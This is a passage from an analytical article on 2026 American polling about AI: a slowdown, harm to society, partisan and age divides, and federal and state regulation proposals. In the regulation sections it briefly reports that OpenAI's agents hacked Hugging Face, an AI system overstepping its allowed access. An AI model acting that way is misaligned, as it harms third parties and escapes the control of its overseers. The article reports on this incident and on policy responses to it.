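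The 2023 sample also left out non-voters, who may be less likely to have an opinion. In Demand Progress' *AI Safety Toplines* (2025), 23% of all adults were unsure about a trade-off between oversight and speed, compared with 19% of registered voters. The 2023 poll does show that slowing AI down was a popular idea years before the companies' leaders took it up. Few people wanted AI to go faster in either year, with 8% in favor of speeding up in 2023 and 8% calling the pace too slow in 2026.

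### Did the companies' calls raise the number?

The order of Ipsos's questions is unknown, so Ipsos may have asked about news of the companies' calls before it asked about a slowdown. Reuters reports the result on news of the calls first, but journalists arrange results to suit a story.

An earlier question can greatly change how people answer a later one. In a 1948 experiment that Herbert Hyman and Paul Sheatsley described in 1950, just over a third of Americans said the United States should admit Communist newspaper reporters. The share rose to nearly three-quarters when interviewers first asked whether the Soviet Union should admit American reporters. The first question had reminded people of fairness, which they then applied to the second.

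A question about the companies' calls to slow down would work differently, by giving people a reason to think the danger is real. Companies make money by selling AI, so they seem to be arguing against their own interests when they ask to go slower. People find such arguments persuasive even from someone they distrust. The psychologists Elaine Walster, Elliot Aronson and Darcy Abrahams tested this in 1966 with arguments supposedly made by a convicted criminal. He changed few minds when he argued for weaker courts but was very persuasive when he argued for stronger ones. The leaders of AI companies are in a similar position, since three-quarters of Americans have little or no trust in them.

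The companies' support could also lead respondents to assume that a slowdown wouldn't ruin the firms, eliminate many jobs or require a fight in Congress. The question might even lead them to read "slowing down" as something the industry has agreed to do rather than something the government forces on it.

The news question would probably raise support for a slowdown overall, though this is a judgment rather than a measurement. But some of the people who told Verasight that the companies' proposed rules mainly benefit the companies might turn against a slowdown when they heard who wanted it. Some Republicans might also remember that Trump opposes one.

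Most respondents had already followed the story, so the question could give new information only to the other 31%. If it moved a tenth of that group from "not sure" to "good", it raised support by 3 points, and 52% would have favored a slowdown without it. If it moved a fifth, it raised support by 6 points, and 49% would have favored a slowdown without it. The effect would be larger if the reminder also swayed people who already knew the story.

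The news question could have turned a near-majority into a majority, but it is unlikely to account for most of the support. Almost four weeks before the chief executives spoke up in September, Just Capital found 72% in favor of pausing or slowing down, although its question also contained a cue, the promise of more careful evaluation.

### Slower for whom, and at what cost?

A respondent could support a slowdown that they imagine includes every country, but strongly object to one that applies only to American companies. Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (2026) comes closest to asking about American restraint alone. In April a majority of voters chose stricter rules for AI even if the US might lose its lead. Change Research works mostly for Democrats and progressive groups, but its question did mention the risk of losing that lead.

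Just Capital asked more directly about the downsides of a pause. 40% of Americans thought that a loss of US technological or military dominance would be a major problem if AI development paused, and 33% said the same of more competition from Chinese AI models. Since 72% supported pausing or slowing, at least 12% of the sample supported it while seeing a loss of dominance as a major problem. Among people who use AI every day, both figures were higher, at 78% for support and 45% for concern about dominance, so at least 23% held both views. These people were willing to accept a serious downside, but many of the other supporters may not have expected much of one.

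An agreement with China would remove the main objection to slowing down, but these polls give little evidence of how Americans would receive one. In May, Fox News (2026) asked about coordinating with other countries in general and found an even split. The AI Policy Institute asked about safety standards shared with allies and warned that China would carry on without restrictions, yet Republicans still supported the standards by 49% to 33%. They might like an agreement better if China had to slow down too, or they might like it less because they wouldn't trust China to keep its word.

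A slowdown imposed by law seems less popular than a slowdown in general. Demand Progress asked 2,000 adults to choose between more government oversight, even if it meant slower progress, and faster progress with less oversight. More oversight won by 54% to 23%, or 70% of those who chose. That is well below the 81% in the Reuters/Ipsos poll, but the questions differ, so dislike of government may be only part of the reason. The Demand Progress question also presented slower progress only as a possible side effect of oversight. A law meant only to slow AI would be closer to the temporary ban that the AI Policy Institute asked about, which lost heavily to safety standards.

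A slowdown would probably be hardest to defend in medicine. The Annenberg Public Policy Center found that 57% of Americans expect AI to help medical research, far more than expect it to help in other fields. Yet in the 2025 Axios Harris poll, 77% wanted companies to take their time even if that delayed breakthroughs. According to Axios, support was highest among baby boomers, at 91%, compared with 63% of millennials. This is a little surprising, since older people are the most likely to need a new treatment soon. But respondents were choosing between delayed breakthroughs and mistakes, with no mention of medicine, and a 70-year-old who wants companies to get AI right might answer differently if the delay applied to a cancer drug.

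## Whether AI is harming society: how the answer options and the respondents differ

In September, 39% of Americans told Reuters and Ipsos that AI was having a negative impact on society, and 11% said the impact was positive. In mid-October, Ipsos asked a similar question for ABC News and *The Washington Post*, and 57% said AI was bad for society while 42% said it was good, according to ABC News. Negative answers were 18 points higher and positive answers 31 points higher, probably because half of the September respondents took neither side, while almost everyone in October picked one. A real 31-point rise in positive opinion is unlikely within three weeks, especially when people were still talking about extinction.

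### How the middle splits when people have to choose

Suppose that opinion did not change between the two polls, that nobody who took a side in September would have switched, and that the questions differed only in whether people could stay in the middle. The September middle group of 50% then divides like this:

negative: 57 − 39 = 18 points

positive: 42 − 11 = 31 points

The last point concerns people who still gave no answer in October. On these assumptions, 63% of those in the middle group who chose a side favored AI, although 78% of those who had taken a side in September opposed it. Sampling error adds about 3 points of uncertainty to each figure, too little to reverse the result.

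The first assumption is fairly safe. President Trump's meeting with tech leaders on 29 September may have reassured some people, and the resignation of OpenAI's David Robinson may have alarmed others, but neither is likely to have moved opinion by more than a few points. The third assumption is weaker. AI having a "negative impact" now is narrower than AI being "bad for society", which can include future harm. The October poll also offered degrees of good and bad. Only 2% chose "extremely good", so 40 of the 42 points came from people who gave a milder answer, and people can call AI somewhat good without holding a strong view.

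In 1980 Stanley Presser and Howard Schuman reported experiments in which one random half of a sample saw a question with a middle option and the other half saw it without one. Offering the option enlarged the middle group but tended not to change the balance between the two sides. If answers about AI followed that pattern, making the September respondents choose a side would have produced about 77% negative and 22% positive, far from the October result. Either AI is an unusual topic, or the two questions differed in some other way that affected the answers.

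AI may well be unusual in how many people find it both useful and worrying. In Ipsos' *Comparing U.S. and global attitudes toward AI* (2026), 49% of American workers said AI had saved them time at work. A bookkeeper who gets home an hour earlier because of AI, but whose daughter can't find a first job because of it, could reasonably call its impact mixed. If a pollster doesn't offer her that option, she may answer based on the time she saves.

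According to the same article, a majority of Americans described AI's impact on society today as mixed, while 35% called it negative and 10% positive. These figures probably come from the same question asked in another month, since Reuters/Ipsos found 36% negative in August. If more than half chose "mixed", no more than about 4% can have been unsure or skipped the question. Most of the September middle group had therefore probably chosen "mixed" rather than being unsure or not answering.

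It would therefore be wrong to drop the middle group and report that 78% of Americans with an opinion find AI harmful. About four in ten think AI's impact is negative on balance, and nearly six in ten lean that way when they have to choose between positive and negative. A headline saying that most Americans consider AI bad for society is accurate only for questions that force this choice.

### Six polls, several questions

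Roser compared five random-sample surveys, including the October poll. The table adds the September Reuters/Ipsos poll to those five. Pew's question is about feelings rather than effects. Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 195* (2026) gives the full wording.

| Poll | What it asked about | Answers offered | Dates in 2026 and sample | Negative | Neither side | Positive |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
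| Lange (Reuters/Ipsos) | AI's impact on society now | Negative, positive, probably "mixed" | 17–20 September, 1,277 adults | 39% | 50% | 11% |
| Gallup, with Bentley University | Whether AI does more harm or more good | More harm, more good, equal amounts | 4–11 May, 3,270 adults | 39% | 52% | 9% |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center | AI's impact on the US over the next 10 years | Two degrees of positive and of negative, or equal | 16 June–19 July, 1,320 adults | 39% | 35% equal, 8% not sure | 18% |
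| Pew Research Center | Feelings about the growing use of AI in daily life | More concerned, more excited, equally both | 22–28 June, 3,488 adults | 52% | 37% equally both, 1% no answer | 9% |
| Quinnipiac University Poll | Whether AI will do more harm or more good in one's own day-to-day life | More harm, more good | 19–23 March, 1,397 adults by telephone | 55% | 11% no opinion | 34% |
| ABC News | Whether AI is good or bad for society | Degrees of good and bad, apparently no middle | 9–13 October, 2,545 adults | 57% | About 1% | 42% |

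The first three polls asked about AI's effects, offered a middle answer and each found 39% negative. A fourth, reported in Pew Research Center's *Americans predict AI’s impact on society, them will be more negative* (2026), found in February that 40% expected a negative impact on society over the next 20 years and 16% a positive one. Such close agreement is partly luck, since each figure has a margin of error. But the two polls without a middle answer found 55% and 57% negative, well above the other four. Across these six results, negative answers averaged about 17 points lower, and positive answers about 25 points lower, in polls with a middle answer.

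The polls also differ in whether they ask about the present or the future. Reuters/Ipsos and Gallup asked about the effect AI is having now, and 11% and 9% of respondents called it positive. Annenberg and Pew asked about its effect over the next 10 or 20 years, and 18% and 16% expected it to be positive. A few more Americans seem to expect benefits than to see them already, though both forecasting questions offered a "somewhat positive" answer, which may have drawn in some mild optimists.

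In Pew's June poll, a majority said they were more concerned than excited about AI, even though they could choose a middle answer. This is probably because feeling concerned is easier than judging whether AI is doing harm, since people can be concerned about something that may never happen. In an Annenberg poll from the same weeks, only 39% expected AI to affect the country for the worse. If the two samples held similar views, at least 13% of adults were more concerned than excited without expecting a bad outcome overall.

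People can be both concerned and excited about AI. In March the Quinnipiac University Poll asked about the two feelings separately, and 80% were very or somewhat concerned while 35% were very or somewhat excited, so at least 15% were both. A question that makes people weigh one feeling against the other can record this overlap only if it offers a middle answer, as Pew's does.

As with risk, people usually rate AI's effect on themselves more favorably than its effect on society. In the October poll, 50% said AI was good for them personally and 49% said it was bad, compared with 42% and 57% for society. In Pew's February survey, 40% gave a negative answer for society and 31% did for themselves, while positive answers were 16% for society and 23% for oneself. The Quinnipiac result doesn't fit this pattern, since 55% expected AI to do more harm than good in their own daily lives. This may be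 because the word "harm" brings scams and fake videos to mind, or because the question was about the future, but both explanations are guesses.

"Society" also covers areas that people judge very differently. Quinnipiac's respondents thought AI would do more harm than good in education by 64% to 27%, but were almost evenly divided on health care, at 45% to 43%. The Annenberg Public Policy Center asked about 13 areas, and the balance of positive over negative answers ranged from +41 points for medical research to −63 for personal privacy and data security. People's answers to a general question about society may therefore depend on which area they have in mind.

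Many people don't hold a fixed view of AI's effect on society. Annenberg interviewed 1,241 people in late winter and again in summer. The national share expecting a negative impact went from 42% to 39%, a change within the margin of error. But the correlation between a person's two answers was only 0.64, where 1 would mean that the first answer predicted the second perfectly. Many people changed their answer over those four months, and the changes largely canceled out. People with such unsettled views are the most likely to be swayed by the answer options.

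Strong opinions about AI are mostly negative. In October, 17% called AI extremely bad for society, while 42% called it good, including only 2% who called it extremely good. Annenberg's figures were less lopsided, with 21% expecting a very negative impact and 8% a very positive one.

### Democrats and Republicans

Democrats are more negative about AI than Republicans, by 5 to 16 points, in every recent poll that gives figures for both. The table includes two polls from opt-in panels, one by the AI Policy Institute and one by YouGov (2026). The YouGov poll asked in May whether people were optimistic or pessimistic about AI's long-term effect on society.

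| Poll in 2026 | Negative answer | Democrats | Independents | Republicans | Gap between the parties |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ABC News, October | Bad for society | 63% | 58% | 47% | 16 points |
| YouGov, May | Pessimistic about the long-term effect on society | 59% | 50% | 46% | 13 points |
| AI Policy Institute, June | More concerned than excited | 61% | 55% | 52% | 9 points |
| Roser, from Pew, June | More concerned than excited | 56% | No figure | 49% | 7 points |
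| Quinnipiac University Poll, March | More harm than good in daily life | 59% | 58% | 52% | 7 points |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center, June–July | Negative impact on the US | 41% | 46% | 36% | 5 points |

One reason for the range is that a middle answer can hide a party difference. In the Annenberg survey, about a third of each party expected equal amounts of good and bad. The negative share in the October poll was higher than in the Annenberg survey by 22 points among Democrats but only 11 points among Republicans, and the positive share among Republicans was 51% rather than 22%. Republicans in the middle seem to lean toward AI when they have to choose, and Democrats in the middle are more evenly divided.

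Another reason is that pollsters differ in whom they count as Democrats and Republicans. Many Americans call themselves independents but usually prefer one party. Annenberg counted most of these people as Democrats or Republicans, which left 157 independents among its 1,320 respondents. Ipsos put 534 of the 1,215 respondents in its August Reuters poll under "independent/other". If Ipsos grouped respondents in much the same way in October, its Democrats and Republicans were a smaller and more committed group, so their answers were likely to differ more.

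Republicans used to be more worried about AI than Democrats. In 2023, 46% of Democrats were more concerned than excited about AI, up from 31% in 2021, according to Pew Research Center (2025). The Republican figure must have been about 59% in 2023, because it fell by 9 points to reach 50% by June 2025. Pew Research Center's *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* put Democrats at 51% that month. Pew's next report on the subject, published on 16 September 2026, was the first to describe Democrats as the more worried party.

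| Year | Democrats more concerned than excited | Republicans more concerned than excited |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2023 | 46% | About 59% |
| 2025 | 51% | 50% |
| 2026 | 56% | 49% |

The change of president in January 2025 only roughly fits the timing of these shifts, though it is an obvious explanation because Trump's enthusiasm for AI could reassure his supporters and worry his opponents. Most of the Republican decline had happened by June 2025, five months into Trump's term, and some of it may have come earlier. Republicans' views have hardly changed since then, and the gap has opened because Democrats became more worried.

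Nearly half of Republicans still call AI bad for society, and Ipsos found that neither party has a significant advantage with voters on the subject. Polls by Quinnipiac and the AI Policy Institute found a wider gap between women and men than between the parties. In Quinnipiac's poll, 61% of women and 49% of men said AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives, a gap of 12 points, compared with 7 points between the parties. In the AI Policy Institute's poll, the gap between women and men was 18 points, twice the gap between the parties. People in households earning over $200,000 were the only group in Quinnipiac's results on daily life to expect more good than harm (52% to 41%).

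If Ipsos released party figures for the September AI questions, the difference between the parties would have a margin of error of nearly 8 points. A gap as large as October's would clearly exceed that margin, but one the size of Pew's or Annenberg's could be due to chance.

### Are young people more negative or less?

In the October poll, 65% of adults under 30 said AI was bad for society, compared with 59% of people in their thirties and 53% of those aged 40 and over. The AI Policy Institute found nearly the reverse age pattern in June, when 41% of likely voters aged 18 to 34 were more concerned than excited about AI, compared with 73% of those aged 65 and over. This was the widest demographic split in its survey. Comparing these two polls with the others helps to explain the contradiction. Pew's age figures come from McClain and Park.

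| Poll | Negative answer | Youngest group | Older group | Young minus old |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center | Negative impact on the US | 47% (18–29) | 30% (65 and over) | +17 points |
| ABC News | Bad for society | 65% (under 30) | 53% (40 and over) | +12 points |
| Quinnipiac University Poll | More harm than good in daily life | 55% (born 1997–2008) | 58% (born 1946–1964) | −3 points |
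| McClain and Park | More concerned than excited | 55% (18–29) | 59% (65 and over) | −4 points |
| AI Policy Institute | More concerned than excited | 41% (18–34) | 73% (65 and over) | −32 points |

Young people come out as more negative when the question is about AI's effect on the country or society. They come out as slightly or much less negative when it is about concern and excitement. Annenberg and Pew both interviewed random panels in June and used the same two age groups, yet the age gap ran in opposite directions, so the wording must account for much of the difference. (With only 213 respondents under 30, Annenberg's gap of 17 points has a margin of about 11, which still leaves the young ahead.)

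Older people can be worried about AI and still expect it to do some good. In the Annenberg survey from late winter, 63% of people aged 65 and over thought AI would help medical research, compared with 43% of adults under 30. But only 4% of older people told Pew they were more excited than concerned, so even moderate worry is enough to tip their answers toward concern. Young adults are more pessimistic about work. In the summer survey, 69% of those under 30 expected AI to be bad for employment, compared with 50% of people over 65, most of whom are retired.

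Wording explains much less of the gap between Pew and the AI Policy Institute, because both asked about concern and excitement in the same month. But people with mixed feelings could choose Pew's middle answer, "equally concerned and excited", while the institute's middle answer, "totally neutral", didn't describe them. This difference seems to account for the high figure among older voters. Among respondents who took a side, 94% of Pew's oldest group were concerned, compared with 86% of the institute's.

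The same adjustment doesn't close the gap between the youngest groups. Among those who took a side, 83% of Pew's youngest group were concerned, compared with 61% of the institute's. The institute's group includes people aged 30 to 34, but Pew's respondents in their thirties and forties were nearly as concerned as those under 30, so the extra five years can't explain much of the gap. The remaining possible explanations are the opt-in panel and the restriction to likely voters.

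Careless clicking, a known problem with opt-in panels, can't fully explain the gap between the institute's results and Pew's. The institute's question had six possible answers, of which two expressed concern, two excitement and two neither, so random clicking would give about a third to each. To turn Pew's 55% concerned and 11% excited into the institute's 41% and 26%, about two-thirds of the young respondents would have had to click at random, which is implausible even without the institute's attention checks. More likely, young people who sign up for online surveys, or who are sure to vote, are keener on AI than others their age. The random samples are the better guide to young adults as a whole, and in those samples a majority gives a negative answer whenever the question offers no middle option or asks about concern.

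Young adults are more negative about AI than their use of it would suggest. In the Annenberg survey, 37% of adults under 30 had used AI many times or almost every day in the past month, compared with 21% of those aged 65 and over. Across all ages, people who used AI more were less negative, probably in part because people who dislike AI avoid it. Frequent users were evenly split, with 29% expecting a negative impact and 29% a positive one. Among people who hadn't used it, 54% expected a negative impact and 9% a positive one.

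Adults under 30 have also quickly become more negative about AI. Gallup found that 27% of them thought AI did more harm than good in 2024, 36% in 2025 and 47% in 2026. In Pew's surveys, the share of this age group who were more concerned than excited rose from 39% in 2024 to 47% in 2025 and 55% in 2026. Among people aged 50 to 64, that share fell from 59% in 2023 to 47% in 2026. Pew's national figure was 52% in both 2023 and 2026, so it doesn't show either change.

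## What Americans want from the federal government, and what it has done

Some Americans who are optimistic about AI still think the government has done too little to regulate it. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI’s Impact* (2026) describes a survey from February and March in which 43% of those who expected AI to have a very positive impact on the country said this, compared with 83% of those who expected a very negative impact.

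Regulating AI can mean setting safety standards, requiring companies to test their models, blocking a release, or making the final decision when the government and a company disagree. State governments can do some of this too. Existing federal rules vary in strictness. Carmakers certify that their own cars meet federal standards, while drug makers must wait for the Food and Drug Administration to approve each new drug. Someone who tells a pollster that they want AI regulated could have either system in mind.

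| Role | What the poll asked about | For | Against | Neither or unsure | Poll |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Standards | Government regulation to ensure public safety | 68% | No figure | No figure | Ipsos, August 2025 |
| Standards | Government-led rather than company-led safety standards | 62% | 24% | 14% | AIPI, June 2026 |
| Standards | Requiring companies to meet independent safety standards, even if AI slows down | 86% | 9% | 5% | Quinnipiac University Poll, September 2026 |
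| Tests | Making companies publish safety-test results | 89% | 11% | Not offered | Verasight, June 2026 |
| Tests | Required rather than voluntary government review of the most capable models | 65% | 22% | 13% | AIPI, June 2026 |
| Blocking | Federal authority to block a system found to pose a risk | 80% | 20% | Not offered | Verasight, June 2026 |
| Last word | Government rather than companies having the final say on safety | 49% | 16% | 35% | Verasight, June 2026 |
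| Federal or state | Federal rather than state governments taking the lead | 52% | 15% | 33% | Annenberg Public Policy Center, February–March 2026 |

### Setting standards

Lange reports that "most" respondents to the September Reuters/Ipsos poll wanted federal officials to play a major role in setting safety standards, but gives no percentage. About two-thirds is a reasonable guess, since questions in other polls about government regulation or government-led standards drew 62% and 68% support. The share could be lower if Ipsos also offered "a minor role" as an answer, which would have attracted people who want only some federal involvement.

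Ipsos had also asked about regulation a year earlier, in August 2025, when it interviewed 4,446 adults from its randomly recruited panel. In that poll, 68% said the government should regulate AI to ensure public safety, and 61% said it should do so to ensure economic stability. Support held across party lines. The lower figure for the economy is a little surprising, because more respondents feared permanent job losses than feared losing control of AI. Perhaps some of them doubted that regulation could prevent job losses.

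The Annenberg Public Policy Center asked whether the government had done too little, too much or about the right amount to regulate AI. In late winter, 65% answered "too little". In June and July, 68% did, while 22% answered "about the right amount" and 8% "too much". The increase in "too little" is within the margin of error. Comparing the same people's answers is more exact, but even among the 1,241 who answered both times, the average shift of 3.4 points could be due to chance. The second round of interviews ended on 19 July, two days before OpenAI disclosed that its agents had hacked Hugging Face, so about two-thirds of Americans thought the government had done too little before they could have heard about the hack.

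In the summer, 58% of Republicans said "too little," compared with 80% of Democrats. A Reuters/Ipsos poll of registered voters in early October found a similar gap, with 80% of Democrats and 61% of Republicans in favor of stricter regulation, according to International Business Times' *Most U.S. Voters Want Stricter AI Rules* (2026). Neither poll measures how much more regulation people want, so a voter who would be content with one new reporting rule gives the same answer as one who wants a federal agency to inspect every model.

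The Quinnipiac University Poll found the largest majority for standards, with 86% in favor of requiring companies to meet independent safety standards even if that slowed AI down. Claims Journal's *AI Safety Measures Widely Backed by Most Americans, Poll Finds* (2026) reported that Quinnipiac interviewed 1,202 adults on 24–27 September. The word "independent" probably raised support because it doesn't specify who would write the standards, so people who distrust both Washington and Silicon Valley could still say yes. When AIPI asked voters to choose between standards led by the government and standards led by companies, 62% chose the government, although that poll also used a different kind of sample and left more people undecided.

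Quinnipiac's respondents seem to have meant the part about slowing down. When asked what AI companies should do, 30% wanted them to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, and 47% wanted them to slow down. The two groups total 77%, not far below the 86%.

Other polls asked about goals without specifying how the government should pursue them. In the September AP-NORC poll, about eight in ten adults called it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same of protecting workers, Fortune reported. About half gave that much importance to promoting innovation, and slightly fewer to competing with China. In May, 40% of registered voters told Fox News it was extremely urgent for the federal government to address AI regulation, and another 37% called it very urgent, according to Balara. A September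 CNN poll also found that Americans wanted more federal oversight, according to The Yeshiva World's *AI ANXIETY* (2026).

### Requiring tests and blocking releases

Verasight asked about three specific powers. It found that 89% of respondents supported making companies publish the results of their safety tests, and 89% supported making them submit their most powerful systems to an independent review before deployment. More than half strongly supported each requirement. Giving the federal government the power to block a risky system had 80% support, including 45% who supported it strongly. People seem to like inspection a little better than prohibition, as one would expect, since a failed inspection doesn't have to lead to a ban.

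Verasight's figures are probably on the high side, because these questions offered no "not sure" answer and included no argument against the proposals. AIPI gave voters the alternative of voluntary review, and 65% still preferred required review. In another question from the same June survey, only 59% supported government testing of models for national security risks. AIPI (2026) had told respondents that the government was already working with major AI companies to let its experts test the most advanced AI, and people may see less need to demand something that is already happening.

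Verasight's question on blocking was about a system "found to pose a risk", which implies that somebody has already examined it and reached a conclusion. People who supported this would not necessarily let officials stop a model on suspicion, or hold back every model until an agency approved it.

Verasight conducted its interviews on 18 and 19 June, six days after the Commerce Department forced Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. This is probably why Verasight's question about trust named Anthropic. Most respondents didn't know enough about the situation to answer it. So 80% of Americans favored a power that the government had in effect just used, and many of them apparently hadn't heard about its use.

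### The last word, and who in government should have it

Verasight also asked who should generally have the final say when the government and AI companies disagree over safety. The government was chosen by 49% of respondents and the companies by 16%, while 35% weren't sure. At least 31% of the sample must therefore have favored a federal power to block risky systems without saying the government should generally have the final say. Some of the difference comes from the "not sure" answer, which only this question offered. But the two answers are also compatible, because someone could want officials to be able to stop a dangerous model and still think engineers are more likely to be right in an ordinary technical dispute.

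Voters have also disagreed about who should oversee AI. In a December 2025 Fox News poll, men and voters aged 65 and over preferred that Congress take control of AI development, while women and younger voters thought the tech industry should monitor its own AI. The women's answer is surprising because women are generally more worried about AI than men, but they may have trusted Congress even less than the industry.

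More Americans want the federal government to lead on AI regulation than want the states to, but most voters would let states regulate it too. In the Annenberg survey, 52% wanted the federal government to lead, 15% wanted the states to, and a third weren't sure. Republicans were less likely than Democrats to choose the federal government (47% to 57%), but only 15% of each party chose the states. In AIPI's poll, half of voters would let states regulate AI until Congress passes federal rules, another 20% would let them set their own rules indefinitely, and only 16% would bar them from regulating AI. In TechNet's 2025 poll, 71% chose a single national policy over 50 state policies, but they may well have wanted Congress to act, rather than wanting the states to stop before it did.

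### Doubts that the government will do it well

Many people who want the government to act on AI don't expect its policy to ensure that the technology is used appropriately. CBS News (2026) and YouGov interviewed 2,064 adults on 13–15 May, and two-thirds thought US government policy certainly or probably would not do so. Most Democrats and most independents held this view, while Republicans were divided. If the Annenberg and CBS samples had similar opinions, at least a third of Americans think the government has done too little and also that its policy won't ensure appropriate use.

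That combination may mean that respondents are criticizing the people in office, in which case they would trust a different administration with the same powers. It may also mean that they think government is bad at regulating fast-moving technology, which is a reason to give it less power. CBS asked respondents for a prediction, and their answers don't distinguish between these views. General discontent must also account for some of the answers, since 73% of adults told AP-NORC in September that the country was heading in the wrong direction.

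Polls that name the people in charge suggest that Americans' views of federal action on AI depend partly on who holds office. In the October Reuters/Ipsos poll, 57% of registered voters said the Trump administration wasn't taking AI's risks seriously enough or at all, and 54% said so of Congress. A third of Republicans said this of the administration, according to 商傳媒's *美國選民憂 AI 威脅，近六成批川普與國會未嚴肅看待* (2026), a Taiwanese report on the poll. In November, 56% of registered voters disapproved of Trump's handling of AI and 26% approved, according to EconoTimes' *Poll Finds 56% Disapprove of Trump's Handling of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). AP-NORC found 67% disapproval in September, but it surveyed all adults rather than only registered voters.

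Yet the opposition hasn't gained much from this. Fortune reported that few Americans in the AP-NORC poll think either party is better at handling AI. The Washington Times (2026) reported that voters in an NBC News survey also trusted neither party to deal adequately with the problems AI will cause. That survey covered 1,000 registered voters and ended in early March.

Annenberg approached the question indirectly by asking whether Kamala Harris, the Democrat who lost to Trump in 2024, would have done a better or worse job than him in eight policy areas. On AI regulation, 24% answered "about the same", the largest share for any of the eight. Matt Levendusky, a political scientist who worked on the survey, thought either party could benefit by convincing the public that it has the right approach. Still, 73% of Democrats and only 8% of Republicans thought Harris would have done better on AI regulation,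 a wide gap, though smaller than those on immigration and inflation.

People also want limits on the government's own use of AI. In the October Reuters/Ipsos poll, 57% of voters opposed letting the US government use AI to choose military targets, up from 49% in August 2025.

### What the White House did

The federal government had taken some action before the September poll. In June Trump issued an executive order calling for a "voluntary framework" that would give the government access to the most capable models up to 30 days before release. According to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026), the order disclaims any licensing requirement. But on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls, which restrict the transfer of sensitive technology to foreigners, to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced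 models. They returned on 1 July. OpenAI also limited the first release of its GPT-5.6 model at the government's request. Lawfare concluded that this amounted to a licensing system in practice.

The order provided for voluntary testing, the option 22% of AIPI's respondents preferred, but the government also blocked a release. That resembles the power 80% of Verasight's respondents supported, but without a public procedure for finding that a system poses a risk. By early October the White House had completed the framework without making its rules public, according to International Business Times. A month later it was still refusing to release information about the framework, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026). Because the main federal policy on AI risks is secret, voters can hardly judge whether officials are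 taking those risks seriously.

In public, Trump played down the risks of AI. He called warnings about it a "hoax", ABC News reported, and wrote in September that the only guardrail AI needed was a "strong and smart" president. He argues that the US must develop AI quickly to keep its lead over China, and that building AI and data centers brings investment and jobs. A White House official said in October that the administration's priority was a booming economy that gives workers more opportunities and limits short-term disruption. Supporters of AI also expect it to speed up scientific discovery and improve health care, and delay would postpone those benefits along with the risks.

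Americans support Trump's goal of staying ahead of China more than his means of reaching it. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 69% agreed that staying ahead was important, but 81% thought safety should come before innovation, Claims Journal reported.

The calls for federal action came from opposite ends of politics. Lange named Senator Bernie Sanders, who sides with the Democrats and is well to the left of most of them, and Steve Bannon, a right-wing ally of Trump and his former chief strategist. Their agreement makes it harder to dismiss AI regulation as one party's project. But they agree only that the government should act, and a coalition like that can split over the details. Sanders' forced pause goes well beyond anything most of Trump's supporters have been asked about.

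On 29 September, a week after Reuters published its poll, Trump hosted AI industry leaders for lunch at the White House. He then announced that they had agreed to police themselves. Claims Journal reported that the companies promised third-party safety assessments of their models and stricter internal controls in place of new federal rules. 商傳媒 reported that the agreement includes independent audits but sets no consequences for a company that breaks it.

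The pledge to undergo independent review comes close to what the public wants, but it is voluntary, whereas 89% of Verasight's respondents favored requiring such review. A company that does badly in an assessment under the pledge can release its model anyway, and under competitive pressure it might. However, a voluntary agreement can start at once and change as the technology does, while a law can take years. It could also give Congress a tested set of rules to copy, but only if the assessors publish enough for outsiders to see whether the companies kept their promises.

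The pledge doesn't seem to have reassured many people. Ipsos began interviewing for its October poll the day after the White House lunch, and most voters still said the administration wasn't taking the risks seriously enough. By 21 October, Trump had also announced an AI task force called the "Super Intelligence Force".

### Three proposals in Congress

Congress had passed no law regulating AI when Reuters published its October poll, and the House was in recess until after the midterm elections on 3 November. By 4 December members had made three major proposals on the most advanced AI, none of which had become law. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) compares them. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of AI models and let the government block dangerous ones, and none would override stronger state laws.

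Under Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act, a regulator would test models and could stop a dangerous one. But the Act sets no binding federal safety standards, which Lange's article says most Americans want federal officials to set. Without a fixed standard, the regulator would have to decide for itself what is dangerous. It could adapt to new kinds of risk, but companies would have little idea in advance of what they have to achieve.

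Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model, which makes it the closest of the three to drug regulation. A power to block lets a model go on sale unless officials object in time, but an approval rule keeps it off the market until they say yes, so an understaffed agency could delay a harmless product for months. The 80% in Verasight's poll supported only a power to block, so quoting that figure in favor of the MONITOR Act's approval rule would be a mistake.

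The SAFE AI Act is a discussion draft with one Republican backer, and its sponsors are still collecting comments. It would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable when their models take unintended actions that affect third parties. If such a law had been in force in July, Hugging Face might have had a claim against OpenAI. The draft would also let the government require limits on how fast AI capabilities grow. It is the only one of the three to include a version of the slowdown that 55% of Americans called a good thing, though Ipsos didn't ask whether the government should impose one. Most of the draft's measures would start only after 18 months.

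These proposals would settle many disputes in the government's favor, since a regulator that can block a model makes the final decision on whether the company may release it. The public is least decided about giving the government that role. Large majorities support testing AI systems and blocking those found to be risky, but only about half of Americans support letting the government generally overrule the companies.

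### State laws

While Congress debated, three large states, California, New York and Illinois, passed their own laws. The details of New York's law and the comparison with California come from The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), and the details of the Illinois audits come from the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

| Law | Starts | Main requirements | Closest role in the polls |
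| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| California SB 53 | January 2026 | Published safety frameworks, incident reports within 15 days, protection for whistleblowers | Disclosure |
| New York RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | Published safety frameworks, reports of critical safety incidents within 72 hours | Disclosure |
| Illinois SB 315 | Start of 2027, with audits from 2028 | Similar to the other two, plus annual independent audits of large developers | Disclosure and independent review |

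A safety framework is a company's own description of how it will look for dangerous abilities in its models and what it will do if it finds them. The state requires the document, but the company decides most of what goes into it. This falls between the two options in AIPI's question on standards, since the companies lead but the government makes them disclose what they are doing. New York's law applies to developers of the most advanced AI that have over $500 million in annual revenue. They must register with the state, and fines for a first violation can reach $1 million. That is at most 0.2% of such a company's annual revenue, so bad publicity may worry it more than the fine.

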